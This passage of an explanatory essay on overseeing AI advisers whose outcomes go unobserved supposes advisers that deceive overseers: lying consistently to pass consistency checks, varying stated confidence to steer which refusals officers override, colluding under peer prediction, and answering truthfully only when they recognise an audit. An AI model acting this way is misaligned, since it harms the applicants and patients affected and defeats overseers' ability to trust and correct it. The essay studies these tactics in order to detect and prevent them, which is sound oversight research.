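Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the training objective, the updates and the choice between versions may not reward or penalize a predictor for what its answers lead to. The predictor may still forecast consequences, and training may correct those forecasts against the fixed data. This requirement excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It would also stop a bank from choosing between versions of an adviser by their scores on approved loans, although the results of those loans may enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

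Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version. Consider two futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, such as ticket 1 or ticket 2 winning a fair lottery, and let σ be the operation that swaps them wherever they appear. The training objective *J* must then satisfy

*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)

for every predictor *Q*, and each training step must treat *Q* and σ*Q* alike. An objective that gave the predictor extra reward for helping ticket 1 to win would fail this test, because after the swap it would be rewarding the opposite influence. The authors admit that the requirement is hard to certify from a model's behaviour.

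They prove that the ideal posterior itself passes the test. Their main theorem then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount, even behind a safety filter:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among predictors that are randomly initialized and untrained. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

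The authors say that the inequality is simple algebra if *C* has a limit. The safety case depends on *C* and *R* both being small, which they argue for but don't prove. They reason that *C* is small because training never uses the consequences of the predictor's answers, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. They reason that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor vets a chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would take 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making every one would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The authors offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

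This reasoning doesn't fit ordinary advice well. Lender B's adviser made one error about self-employed applicants and applied it 500 times, rather than making 500 independent errors, and there is no reason to think such errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data.

The proposal is still a design. It specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. The predictor isn't meant to start from a pretrained language model, so today's commercial chatbots wouldn't qualify. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

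Some people doubt that neutral training would produce a neutral model. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* discusses an argument that the best predictor of the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning works across many kinds of problem. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal-seeker would have to keep a large set of false answers consistent with one another and with the data, which would make it less accurate. They concede that a model might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which their method would not reveal. Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has yet built such a predictor.

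### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the strongest objection to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Somebody has to read the answer before anyone can use it. Heitzig argues that if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, the company forecast of 6 was wrong for every investor who saw it.

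How much this matters to a decision maker depends on how the advice affects the outcome. If drug A works for 50% of patients, "50% if you prescribe A" remains true after the doctor reads it, because the forecast affects which drug the doctor chooses but not how well the drug works. A forecast of repayment "if approved" also holds as long as every approved applicant gets the same loan on the same terms. It goes wrong if the lender uses the forecast to set the interest rate, or if the applicant hears about it and gives up. Listing each combination of loan and interest rate as a separate option would fix the first problem but not the second.

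Bengio and colleagues ask their predictor what would happen if the system published a given number, rather than asking it to assume that nobody reads the answer. They then look for a number that would still be right once published. The software around the predictor makes the final choice, using written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig accepts most of this but worries about cases with several such numbers. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Choosing one therefore sets the company's chance of success, and a capable system might learn to exploit whatever rule is used to choose.

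Heitzig's alternative is to report a set of values chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set *C*. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Readers can narrow the set however they like and act on the part they choose, and the result will still be in the set. Every value in the set could also come about in this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists and is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to the ordinary single forecast.

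The rule is easier to apply if the answer has to be an interval. The interval runs from the result if no answer were given to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on, provided that higher forecasts never lead to lower results and that people's reaction to a range lies between their reactions to the values inside it. For the company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the oracle would report a profit between 6 and 10.5. If investors responded to the midpoint of that range, 8.25, the company would make 9.15, which is within the range.

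The startup example shows the drawbacks. With no forecast, its chance of success is 40%, and repeated forecasting from there lowers it to 10%. Heitzig's smallest set therefore contains only values between 10% and 40%, and the founder never learns that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. A second version of the rule includes every forecast that would come true, but its range of 10% to 90% is too wide to be much help. A fixed rule removes the oracle's discretion, but the answer still affects the company, and the first version gives investors only the pessimistic part of the range.

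Applying the rule also requires knowing how people would react to reports the oracle never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because people can observe only what happens after the report it does make, which leaves every alternative report an untried option.

### What is left when nobody tries the option

A disinterested adviser that learned from Lender B's loans would probably underrate self-employed applicants just as the old one did. The mistake would not be deliberate, but the applicants would be no better off.

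Even so, such an adviser would make exploration more productive, because it would gain nothing by faking certainty to keep the lender from testing an option. The lender could ask it how likely it is that more than 60% of all self-employed applicants would repay. An answer of 1% would mean the adviser had strong evidence of a lower repayment rate, while 30% would suggest it was mostly guessing and a few test loans would be worthwhile. The 40% forecast for a single applicant doesn't distinguish between these cases.

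This relies on the adviser recognizing the limits of its evidence. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, their predictor would rarely be confident when the data don't justify it. But they assume that the predictor converges on the ideal posterior for the questions people typically ask, and they warn that it may still be overconfident on unusual ones. Questions about untried options may well be among those.

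The lender's record can't show whether an adviser is disinterested, because an honest adviser and a scheming one could make identical forecasts for every approved loan. The overseer would have to inspect how the developer trained the adviser, including what data it learned from, what it was rewarded for and how the developer chose between versions. The overseer can do this without lending to anyone. A bank that buys its adviser from a vendor would need access to the vendor's training records, and it would have to check more than the repayment data, because a vendor that fine-tuned the model on whether loan officers accepted its recommendations would also be rewarding it for influencing decisions.

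## Judging advice without observing its outcome

A bank can know exactly how a vendor trained its AI adviser and still not know whether a particular loan refusal was right, because nobody will ever see whether the applicant would have repaid. Some researchers think overseers can judge such advice much as courts judge testimony about events that nobody can replay. Lawyers look for contradictions in a witness's story, compare it with other witnesses' accounts, and check it against documents written for another purpose. Most of these checks can be applied to AI advice without making test loans or withholding advice, and they cover refusals as easily as approvals.

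### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose Lender B asks its adviser about self-employed applicants, none of whom get loans. The adviser gives them a 40% chance of repaying. In separate sessions, it gives 45% to those who have been in business for less than five years and 55% to the rest. Whatever the mix of the two groups, the figure for all self-employed applicants must lie between 45% and 55%, so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong. The lender has found an error in forecasts about people it never lent to, although it can't tell which forecast to correct.

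*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test for models whose answers people can't verify. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers break the relation. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, failed some of these tests. Rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but in rare cases it drastically changed the engine's evaluation. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played that move.

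They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the criminal records altered. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to a suspect with the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. An overseer can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing how the detained suspect would have behaved.

Random testing misses many such failures. Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for chess positions where the engine would fail, and found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as with random sampling.

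Contradictions also differ in size, and an overseer needs a way to compare them, such as a measure based on betting. If someone's forecasts contradict each other, a bettor who treats them as prices can put together a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts obey the laws of probability exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them.

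*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a model that forecast a share price and put the chance of a small fall at 40.00%, the chance of a small rise at 38.33%, and the chance of one or the other at 81.67%. A bettor could buy $1 bets on the fall and the rise for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on either happening for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps about 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction is the same size, raising each of the first two forecasts by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1.

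### Whether consistent advisers are more accurate

An overseer cares about contradictions mainly as a sign of inaccuracy, and the evidence that they are one is fairly good. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would flatter their accuracy. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that leaks of this kind make many claims about forecasting skill hard to trust.)

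How well consistency predicts accuracy depends on the check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten checks on two sets of questions whose answers later became known. The best predictor was a check on conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives an interest rate cut a 50% chance, and a rise in house prices a 40% chance if the cut happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The simplest check, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that violated it less tended to be less accurate.

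Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models tend to be better at everything, so consistency is useful for comparing models off the shelf but much less useful once a developer trains for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that removed its own contradictions by betting against itself. It became more consistent on the checks they used to build it, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

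Later work improved both consistency and accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the forecasts together. This cut the measured contradictions by 82–90% and the average squared error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%, so much of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making the numbers agree. When they instead asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts, the measured contradictions disappeared but the error rose by 4%.

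Developers may soon routinely train models for consistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books as a training objective for language models, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a training penalty for incoherence. Both could make advisers more useful, but an overseer would then learn less from seeing an adviser pass a consistency test.

How the overseer asks also affects how often a model contradicts itself. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, as different users would. When they asked one model all 14 questions about a share at once, its contradictions almost vanished. Contradictions became more common if the user added an irrelevant remark about having had coffee, and much more common if the remark was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

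Checking an adviser's answers for consistency would not catch a capable liar. Suppose an adviser says that drug A works for 20% of patients when it knows the figure is 50%. It only has to answer every other question as if 20% were correct. It would say that the drug fails 80% of the time, and would give figures for older and younger patients that average 20%. Its answers would agree across sessions and however the questions were worded.

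The overseer's best chance of catching a lie is to ask questions that connect it to known facts. If a neighbouring hospital reports that drug A works for half of its patients, an adviser that gives a different figure has to explain why patients here are different, and the overseer may be able to check that explanation. But a small lie needs little explanation. An adviser can keep an applicant below a 60% cutoff by forecasting 58% when its actual estimate is 65%, without contradicting anything on file.

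### Treating expert agreement as the answer

When a case has no observed outcome, people can judge it themselves, as Christiano's panels of overseers do for a random sample of cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) instead uses decisions that experts have already made, on the reasoning that if nearly every expert turns down a certain kind of case, they probably have good reason to.

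At a bank, the method would work like this:

1. Train a model to predict whether a loan officer would approve each applicant. This model has complete data, since every applicant got a decision.
2. Find the applicants whom officers would almost never approve, say with a propensity below 5%.
3. Record the refused applicants in this group as people who would have defaulted.
4. For everyone else, use the repayments the bank observed, with inverse-propensity weighting if necessary.

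The method therefore fills in outcomes exactly where weighting fails for lack of overlap. In those cases it deliberately counts a refusal as a failure to repay, which would be a serious mistake if a bank did it for every refusal. The method's validity depends on whether the experts agree because they are right.

The 2018 paper tried the method on calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. There were very few kinds of call that almost all the workers turned away, so the added labels made little difference to the model's measured performance.

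De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Only one worker assesses each call, and night-shift workers hear different calls from day-shift workers, so apparent agreement may be one person's habit. The improved method estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. If a prediction depends heavily on one or two workers, the method doesn't count it as evidence of agreement.

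De-Arteaga and colleagues applied this to 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. A model trained only on whether a child was later removed from home tended to miss families who needed other kinds of help. Adding the workers' agreement made the model better at finding families to whom the county offered services, and cases in which an investigator confirmed the allegations, while it remained about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could measure this only among calls that workers had chosen to investigate, so the results support learning from what workers agree to investigate but don't show whether the calls they agree to turn away are safe to ignore.

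De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated triage decisions using real emergency-department records to see what happens when experts share a bias. The table shows the chance that each model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated bias | Model trained on outcomes alone | Model that also learns from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
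| All the experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handles the first two kinds of bias because the experts still disagree about many women, and it ignores cases of disagreement. When all the experts share the prejudice, the method treats it as knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the added labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the worst simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 0.59, compared with 0.10 to 0.21 in the others. A large shift is only a warning, though, since the labels might be correcting an earlier bias, and no check on the data alone can establish that the experts are right.

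An adviser judged by expert agreement scores best by repeating what the experts believe, even if it has better information. The same is true of an adviser that predicts a panel's verdicts. An adviser judged by agreement could also create that agreement itself, if officers come to share its low forecasts. The Allegheny data avoid this danger because they predate the county's risk model. A bank could avoid it too by keeping a set of decisions its officers made before they had an adviser.

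### Scoring reports against other reports

Under peer prediction, people are paid according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, so neither an outcome nor a trusted judge is needed. If two advisers were paid whenever they agreed, they could collect full pay by both giving the same answer every time, whatever the question. Better versions reward an adviser only for telling the overseer something that helps predict what the other adviser will say.

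Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with three roles. A source and a target each answer the same question, and an "expert", which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer was before and after reading the source's. The source earns

log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer).

Suppose two advisers assess applicants whom a bank has refused. Each privately thinks half of them are good risks, and when one thinks an applicant is good, the other agrees 80% of the time. One adviser, the source, is scored against the other, the target, and both are honest. If both say "good", the source scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the source says "good" and the target says "bad", the source scores ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The source's average score is 0.19. The table compares this with other strategies, and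 with a scheme that gives 1 point for each agreement.

| What the advisers do | Average pay for agreement | Average peer-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| One is honest, the other says the opposite of what it thinks | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Both always say "bad" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think, and the expert knows it | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Both say "bad" for the self-employed half of applicants and "good" for the rest | 1.00 | 0.69 |

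An adviser loses reward by lying if the other is honest, but honesty isn't the only stable arrangement. If one adviser always says "bad", the other's answers can't help predict what it will say, so the other gains nothing by being honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Peer prediction at least gives advisers less reward in this equilibrium than when both are honest, whereas rewarding agreement gives them more.

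Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough varied participants and experts. But they assume that a dishonest participant can only alter its own honest answer, for example by reversing it. In the last row of the table, the advisers violate that assumption by ignoring what they know about each applicant and answering according to employment status, so their answers match perfectly and they score higher than they would by being honest. They would get the full score if the expert noticed only that their answers always match, but zero if it worked out the rule, because it could then predict both answers from the file.

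Trials on language models are promising. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model used to produce the scores was about 60 times smaller. This method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

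Small experts often did better than large ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on the witness's testimony than one who can, so misleading testimony harms that juror's predictions more and the witness gets a lower score.

The results varied a lot by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Predicting whether a refused borrower would have repaid may well be closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to mathematics. An overseer can choose a suitable expert by testing several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, but a bank knows the outcomes only of the loans it made.

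Peer prediction is also vulnerable to collusion. In one trial with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. Using a smaller expert reduced the problem, but Qiu and colleagues have no general guarantee against collusion. Peer prediction also fails to catch a mistake that two advisers share because they learned from the same loans. It rewards them both, since each one's answer predicts the other's well.

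A well-informed adviser can also exploit peer prediction when its peers are honest and independent. Its score depends only on information that helps predict another adviser's answer. If it alone knows that a certain trade is about to recover, and nothing the others say depends on this, it can hide the fact from the bank without lowering its score. Peer prediction is therefore weakest at eliciting the knowledge that makes one adviser better than the rest.

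### Records that exist whether or not anyone acted

We can sometimes learn something about an option that wasn't tried. A hospital that sends a patient home without testing for a heart attack has no test result, but if the patient later returns to hospital or dies, somebody will record it.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) used an algorithm to judge doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They trained it to forecast each emergency patient's risk, then looked for patients whom doctors had treated differently from what the forecast implied. A doctor who doesn't test a high-risk patient may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something reassuring that isn't in the file. What happened to the patient afterwards helps distinguish the two, because patients whom doctors had good reason not to test should have done well.

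High-risk patients whom doctors left untested went on to have serious health problems, and some died. Doctors also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who didn't benefit. Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* puts the share of wasted tests at up to 90%. An overseer who looked only at test results could have found the wasted tests, but not the untested patients who needed one.

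The same approach works wherever someone outside the decision keeps a record, as hospitals did in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. A lender might learn from a credit bureau whether people it refused repaid loans from its competitors. This evidence is less direct because a competitor's loan may have been smaller or cheaper, and people every lender refused have no loans to look up.

The choice of outcome needs care. Obermeyer asks which variable should count as a heart attack, such as a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) or a characteristic pattern on an electrocardiogram. If doctors measure these mostly in patients they already suspect of having a heart attack, the labels are again selective. Deaths are harder to miss, but patients also die of other causes.

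More fundamentally, follow-up data show what happened without the action, but not what would have happened with it. Suppose an adviser recommends against testing 1,000 patients and puts each one's risk of a heart attack within a month at 1%. If 60 of them have heart attacks in that time, the hospital knows that the adviser was badly wrong. But the adviser could have said that the risk was 6% and that testing wouldn't improve these patients' chances. The 60 heart attacks would then match its forecast, however many of them testing might have prevented. A clever adviser that wanted to deceive the hospital would therefore be truthful about how patients do without the test and lie about how much the test would help.

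To expose that lie, the hospital has to compare similar patients who did and didn't get the test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* does this with a natural experiment, in which doctors on some hospital shifts test more patients than doctors on others. Suppose doctors test 20% of patients on some shifts and 10% on others, the patients are otherwise alike, and 30 in 1,000 die on the shifts with more testing, compared with 34 in 1,000 on the rest. For every 1,000 patients, the 100 extra tests then saved about four lives, and an adviser that called them useless was wrong. But if doctors on every shift followed the same adviser, the difference in testing would disappear. The hospital could still count heart attacks accurately, but it couldn't tell how many it could have prevented.

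## What the adviser knows, and whether it can tell when it is checked

The proposed statistical corrections work only if outcomes are missing for reasons an evaluator can measure, and the proposed audits work only if the adviser gives the same advice whether or not anyone will check it. Researchers have recently measured something close to each of these conditions, though seldom in lending.

### When everyone follows the adviser

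Suppose an adviser applies a fixed rule to every loan file *x*, and officers override a share *v*(*x*) of its recommendations on files of that kind. The propensity of approval is then

- 1 − *v*(*x*) if the adviser recommends approval
- *v*(*x*) if it recommends refusal.

If nobody overrides the adviser, everyone it opposes has a propensity of zero, and inverse-propensity weighting has no outcomes to work with.

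The doubly robust estimator still produces a number, which may be worse than producing none. In a group with no approved applicants, it has no repayment outcomes to correct the forecast it started from, so the estimate is just that forecast. If the evaluator takes the forecast from the adviser, the estimate repeats whatever the adviser claimed. At Lender B, the estimated repayment rate for self-employed applicants would be the adviser's 40%, when the true rate was 70%.

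Zero propensities are common even without AI. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for pretrial release. The paper argues that such gaps are to be expected, because people never see the outcomes of the cases they find easiest to reject. If everyone follows a fixed adviser, the gap extends to every case below its cutoff, including the close ones.

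The bank then sees outcomes for the people the adviser opposed only when officers override the adviser. It can use those outcomes in weighting if officers override at random or for reasons the bank has on file, but officers usually override because of something that isn't in the file.

### How an adviser can choose its own evidence

The adviser can also influence which of its refusals officers override. Suppose 1,000 self-employed applicants have identical files. Of these, 600 are strong, with a 90% chance of repaying, and 400 are weak, with a 40% chance, so 70% of the group would repay. The adviser can tell them apart, perhaps because it reads bank statements that the lender doesn't keep, but it forecasts a 40% chance of repayment for everyone and recommends refusing all of them.

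Officers override 40 of the recommendations. An evaluator who sees 40 loans among 1,000 identical files calculates a 4% propensity to receive a loan and so counts each repayment as 25, which makes the estimate depend on who got the loans.

| How the 40 overrides came about | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Loans repaid | Estimated repayment rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers chose at random | 24 | 16 | 28 | 70% |
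| Officers noticed some of the strong applicants | 36 | 4 | 34 | 85% |
| The adviser sounded certain about strong applicants and doubtful about weak ones | 0 | 40 | 16 | 40% |

If officers have good private information, the estimate is too high. If the adviser varies how certain it sounds, officers use their overrides on the weak applicants, and 40% of those repay, as the adviser forecast. The adviser's record then looks perfect and the correction appears to confirm it, but the 600 people who could have proved it wrong never get a loan. Having a hundred times as many applicants would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 40%.

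Partial steering can be enough. If officers also lent to six of the strong applicants, borrowers would repay about 21 of the 46 loans. The estimate would rise to 47%, still well below the lender's 60% cutoff.

The lender can partly protect itself by storing everything the adviser tells its officers, including how certain it sounds. The evaluator would then see that 40 loans went to one group of 400 applicants and none went to the other 600. It still wouldn't know how the 600 would have repaid, so it would report a range of 16% to 76% for all the applicants instead of a false 40%.

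There is some evidence that advisers could influence overrides in this way. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, draw on earlier research showing that people's willingness to accept contrary advice depends on their own confidence and on the confidence the AI reports. They propose training an adviser on a model of when a particular expert accepts contrary advice, so that it can be convincing where that helps and offer no advice where it would waste the expert's time. Their training objective includes whether the expert's final decision is right. But an adviser with the same model of the expert, rewarded only on observed repayments, would have the information it needs to steer the overrides.

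The format of the advice can also affect how often people follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed wrong diagnoses in 63% to 80% of cases when the model listed possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave its standard output.

A lender can test whether its overrides are misleading by approving a random sample of the refused applicants. In the steering example, about 28 of 40 randomly chosen borrowers would repay, compared with 16 of the 40 whom officers chose, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If the two rates were close, the lender would have some reason to trust corrections based on its other overrides from the same period.

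### How often people follow AI advice

The fewer overrides there are, the less evidence an evaluator has. But counting how often people agree with an AI exaggerates how often they follow it, because they might have made the same decision anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore measures how often people who first disagreed with the AI then adopted its recommendation.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that when physicians saw a wrong suggestion from the AI, they made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software generated a wrong suggestion but hid it, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

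Reliance can still be high when it is measured only on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and clinicians then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases. Professors accepted it in 66% of their disagreements and senior residents in 84%.

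When clinicians gave way to the AI, it was correct in 96% of cases. When they overrode it, they were correct in only 32%. The AI was therefore correct in at most 68% of the overridden cases, so clinicians tended to override it where it was weaker. The researchers knew the right diagnosis for every image. An evaluator who knew it only for the overridden cases, and gave those extra weight, would have badly underestimated the AI.

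People outside medicine also defer readily to AI. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people across three experiments answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed over 90% of the assistant's correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

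Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied real decisions in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. In a control group that had only talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, so part of the 75.6% probably reflects how people answer such questions. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

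When the decision is a quantity, people often follow advice only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. 81% then changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, but only about halfway. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The experiment took place in spring 2024, with models that are now old. Unlike a yes-or-no loan decision, partial following leaves an evaluator with some variation to study.

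Professionals don't always defer, as the Dane County judge showed by departing from the tool's visible recommendation in about a quarter of cases. For a lender, though, the overall rate of disagreement matters less than what happens to the applicants the adviser opposes. Their propensity of approval is

(share whom officers would approve unaided) × (share of those disagreements in which officers stand firm).

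If officers would approve 10% of these applicants unaided, and give way as often as the clinicians with the ear images, the propensity is 10% × 21%, or about 2%. Each loan then stands for about 48 applicants. With shares of 5% and 10%, the propensity would be 0.5% and each loan would stand for 200.

### Whether reliance grows with use

Both shares could well fall over time, as officers absorb the adviser's opinions and get used to deferring to it. Most of the evidence suggests this, but none of it comes from studies of professionals who receive advice for years.

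The largest data set covers programmers who use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and letting an agent act is different from accepting its advice.

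*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found a similar drift in a shorter experiment. Over three rounds, people answered questions about videos and could either watch the relevant part or ask an AI. By the last round, 15% more participants went straight to the AI for short videos and 17% more for long ones. Some participants did react to bad answers. For short videos, 15.7% asked the AI and then checked the video when the AI was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful.

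*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that signs of potential disempowerment, such as users letting the AI make personal decisions for them, became more common over time in conversations submitted as feedback. The paper cautions that the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

Reliance can also start low and rise because managers want it to. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool in Kenyan clinics that used red alerts to warn clinicians about serious problems. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians whose alerts were hidden. After coaching and weekly feedback, those who could see the alerts acted on them much more often. That was presumably good for patients, but training staff to act on advice also reduces the number of overrides.

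Advice may also weaken the judgment behind the remaining overrides. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports an experiment with about 300 chess players, some of whom were told the best move at critical moments. They played that move well but made more mistakes on the following moves, when they had no help. Players told only that the moment was critical did better afterwards, and for experts this hint gave over 70% of the benefit of the full answer. A lender could similarly have its adviser flag difficult applications without recommending a decision, which would also leave more variation in the record.

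A lender could test whether its officers are becoming more reliant on the advice by picking a random sample of cases and having them write down a decision in each before they see the advice. After a year or two, it would know whether they were disagreeing with the advice less often, changing their decision to match it more often when they disagreed, or both.

### What an audit finds if the adviser can recognize it

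An override is a kind of check, and the adviser in the steering example succeeded because it could influence which of its recommendations were checked. Formal audits have the same weakness if the adviser can recognize them.

Suppose a bank audits some of its cases. The adviser recognizes a share *h* of the audited cases and mistakes a share *f* of the others for audits. It tells the truth whenever it suspects an audit and lies otherwise. The auditors then find lies in a share 1 − *h* of the cases they check, while the adviser lies in a share 1 − *f* of the others. If *h* is 80% and *f* is 20%, the auditors find lies in 20% of the cases they check, while the adviser lies in 80% of the others.

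Recognition also makes lies harder to deter. When a case looks ordinary to the adviser, the chance that it is in fact an audit is

*q*(1 − *h*) / [*q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

If the adviser can't recognize audits and *q* is 10%, this chance is 10%, so a penalty nine times the gain is enough, as before. With *h* at 80% and *f* at 20%, the chance drops to 2.7% and the penalty has to be 36 times the gain. If *h* rises to 99%, the penalty has to be 720 times the gain.

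The bank can solve this problem by randomly choosing which files to audit only after the adviser has committed to its advice, as in Christiano's scheme for human oversight. A file can't contain traces of a decision nobody has made yet, so the adviser can't predict an audit better than chance. Then *h* equals *f*, and the formula gives *q* again.

This works only if the bank draws the audits from real applications, stores the advice where the adviser can't revise it, and keeps the lottery out of the adviser's reach. The bank also has to avoid patterns in what it audits, since an adviser that knows the bank audits only large loans can lie about small ones. To audit a refusal, the bank needs something to compare the advice with. If the lottery leads it to make the loan, it can compare the advice with whether the borrower repays.

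A vendor's test suite can't benefit from this, because its cases are tests from the start. Follow-up questions, such as those meant to find contradictions, also can't benefit if their wording reveals the check. Whether such checks still work depends on how well models recognize them.

### How well models recognize tests

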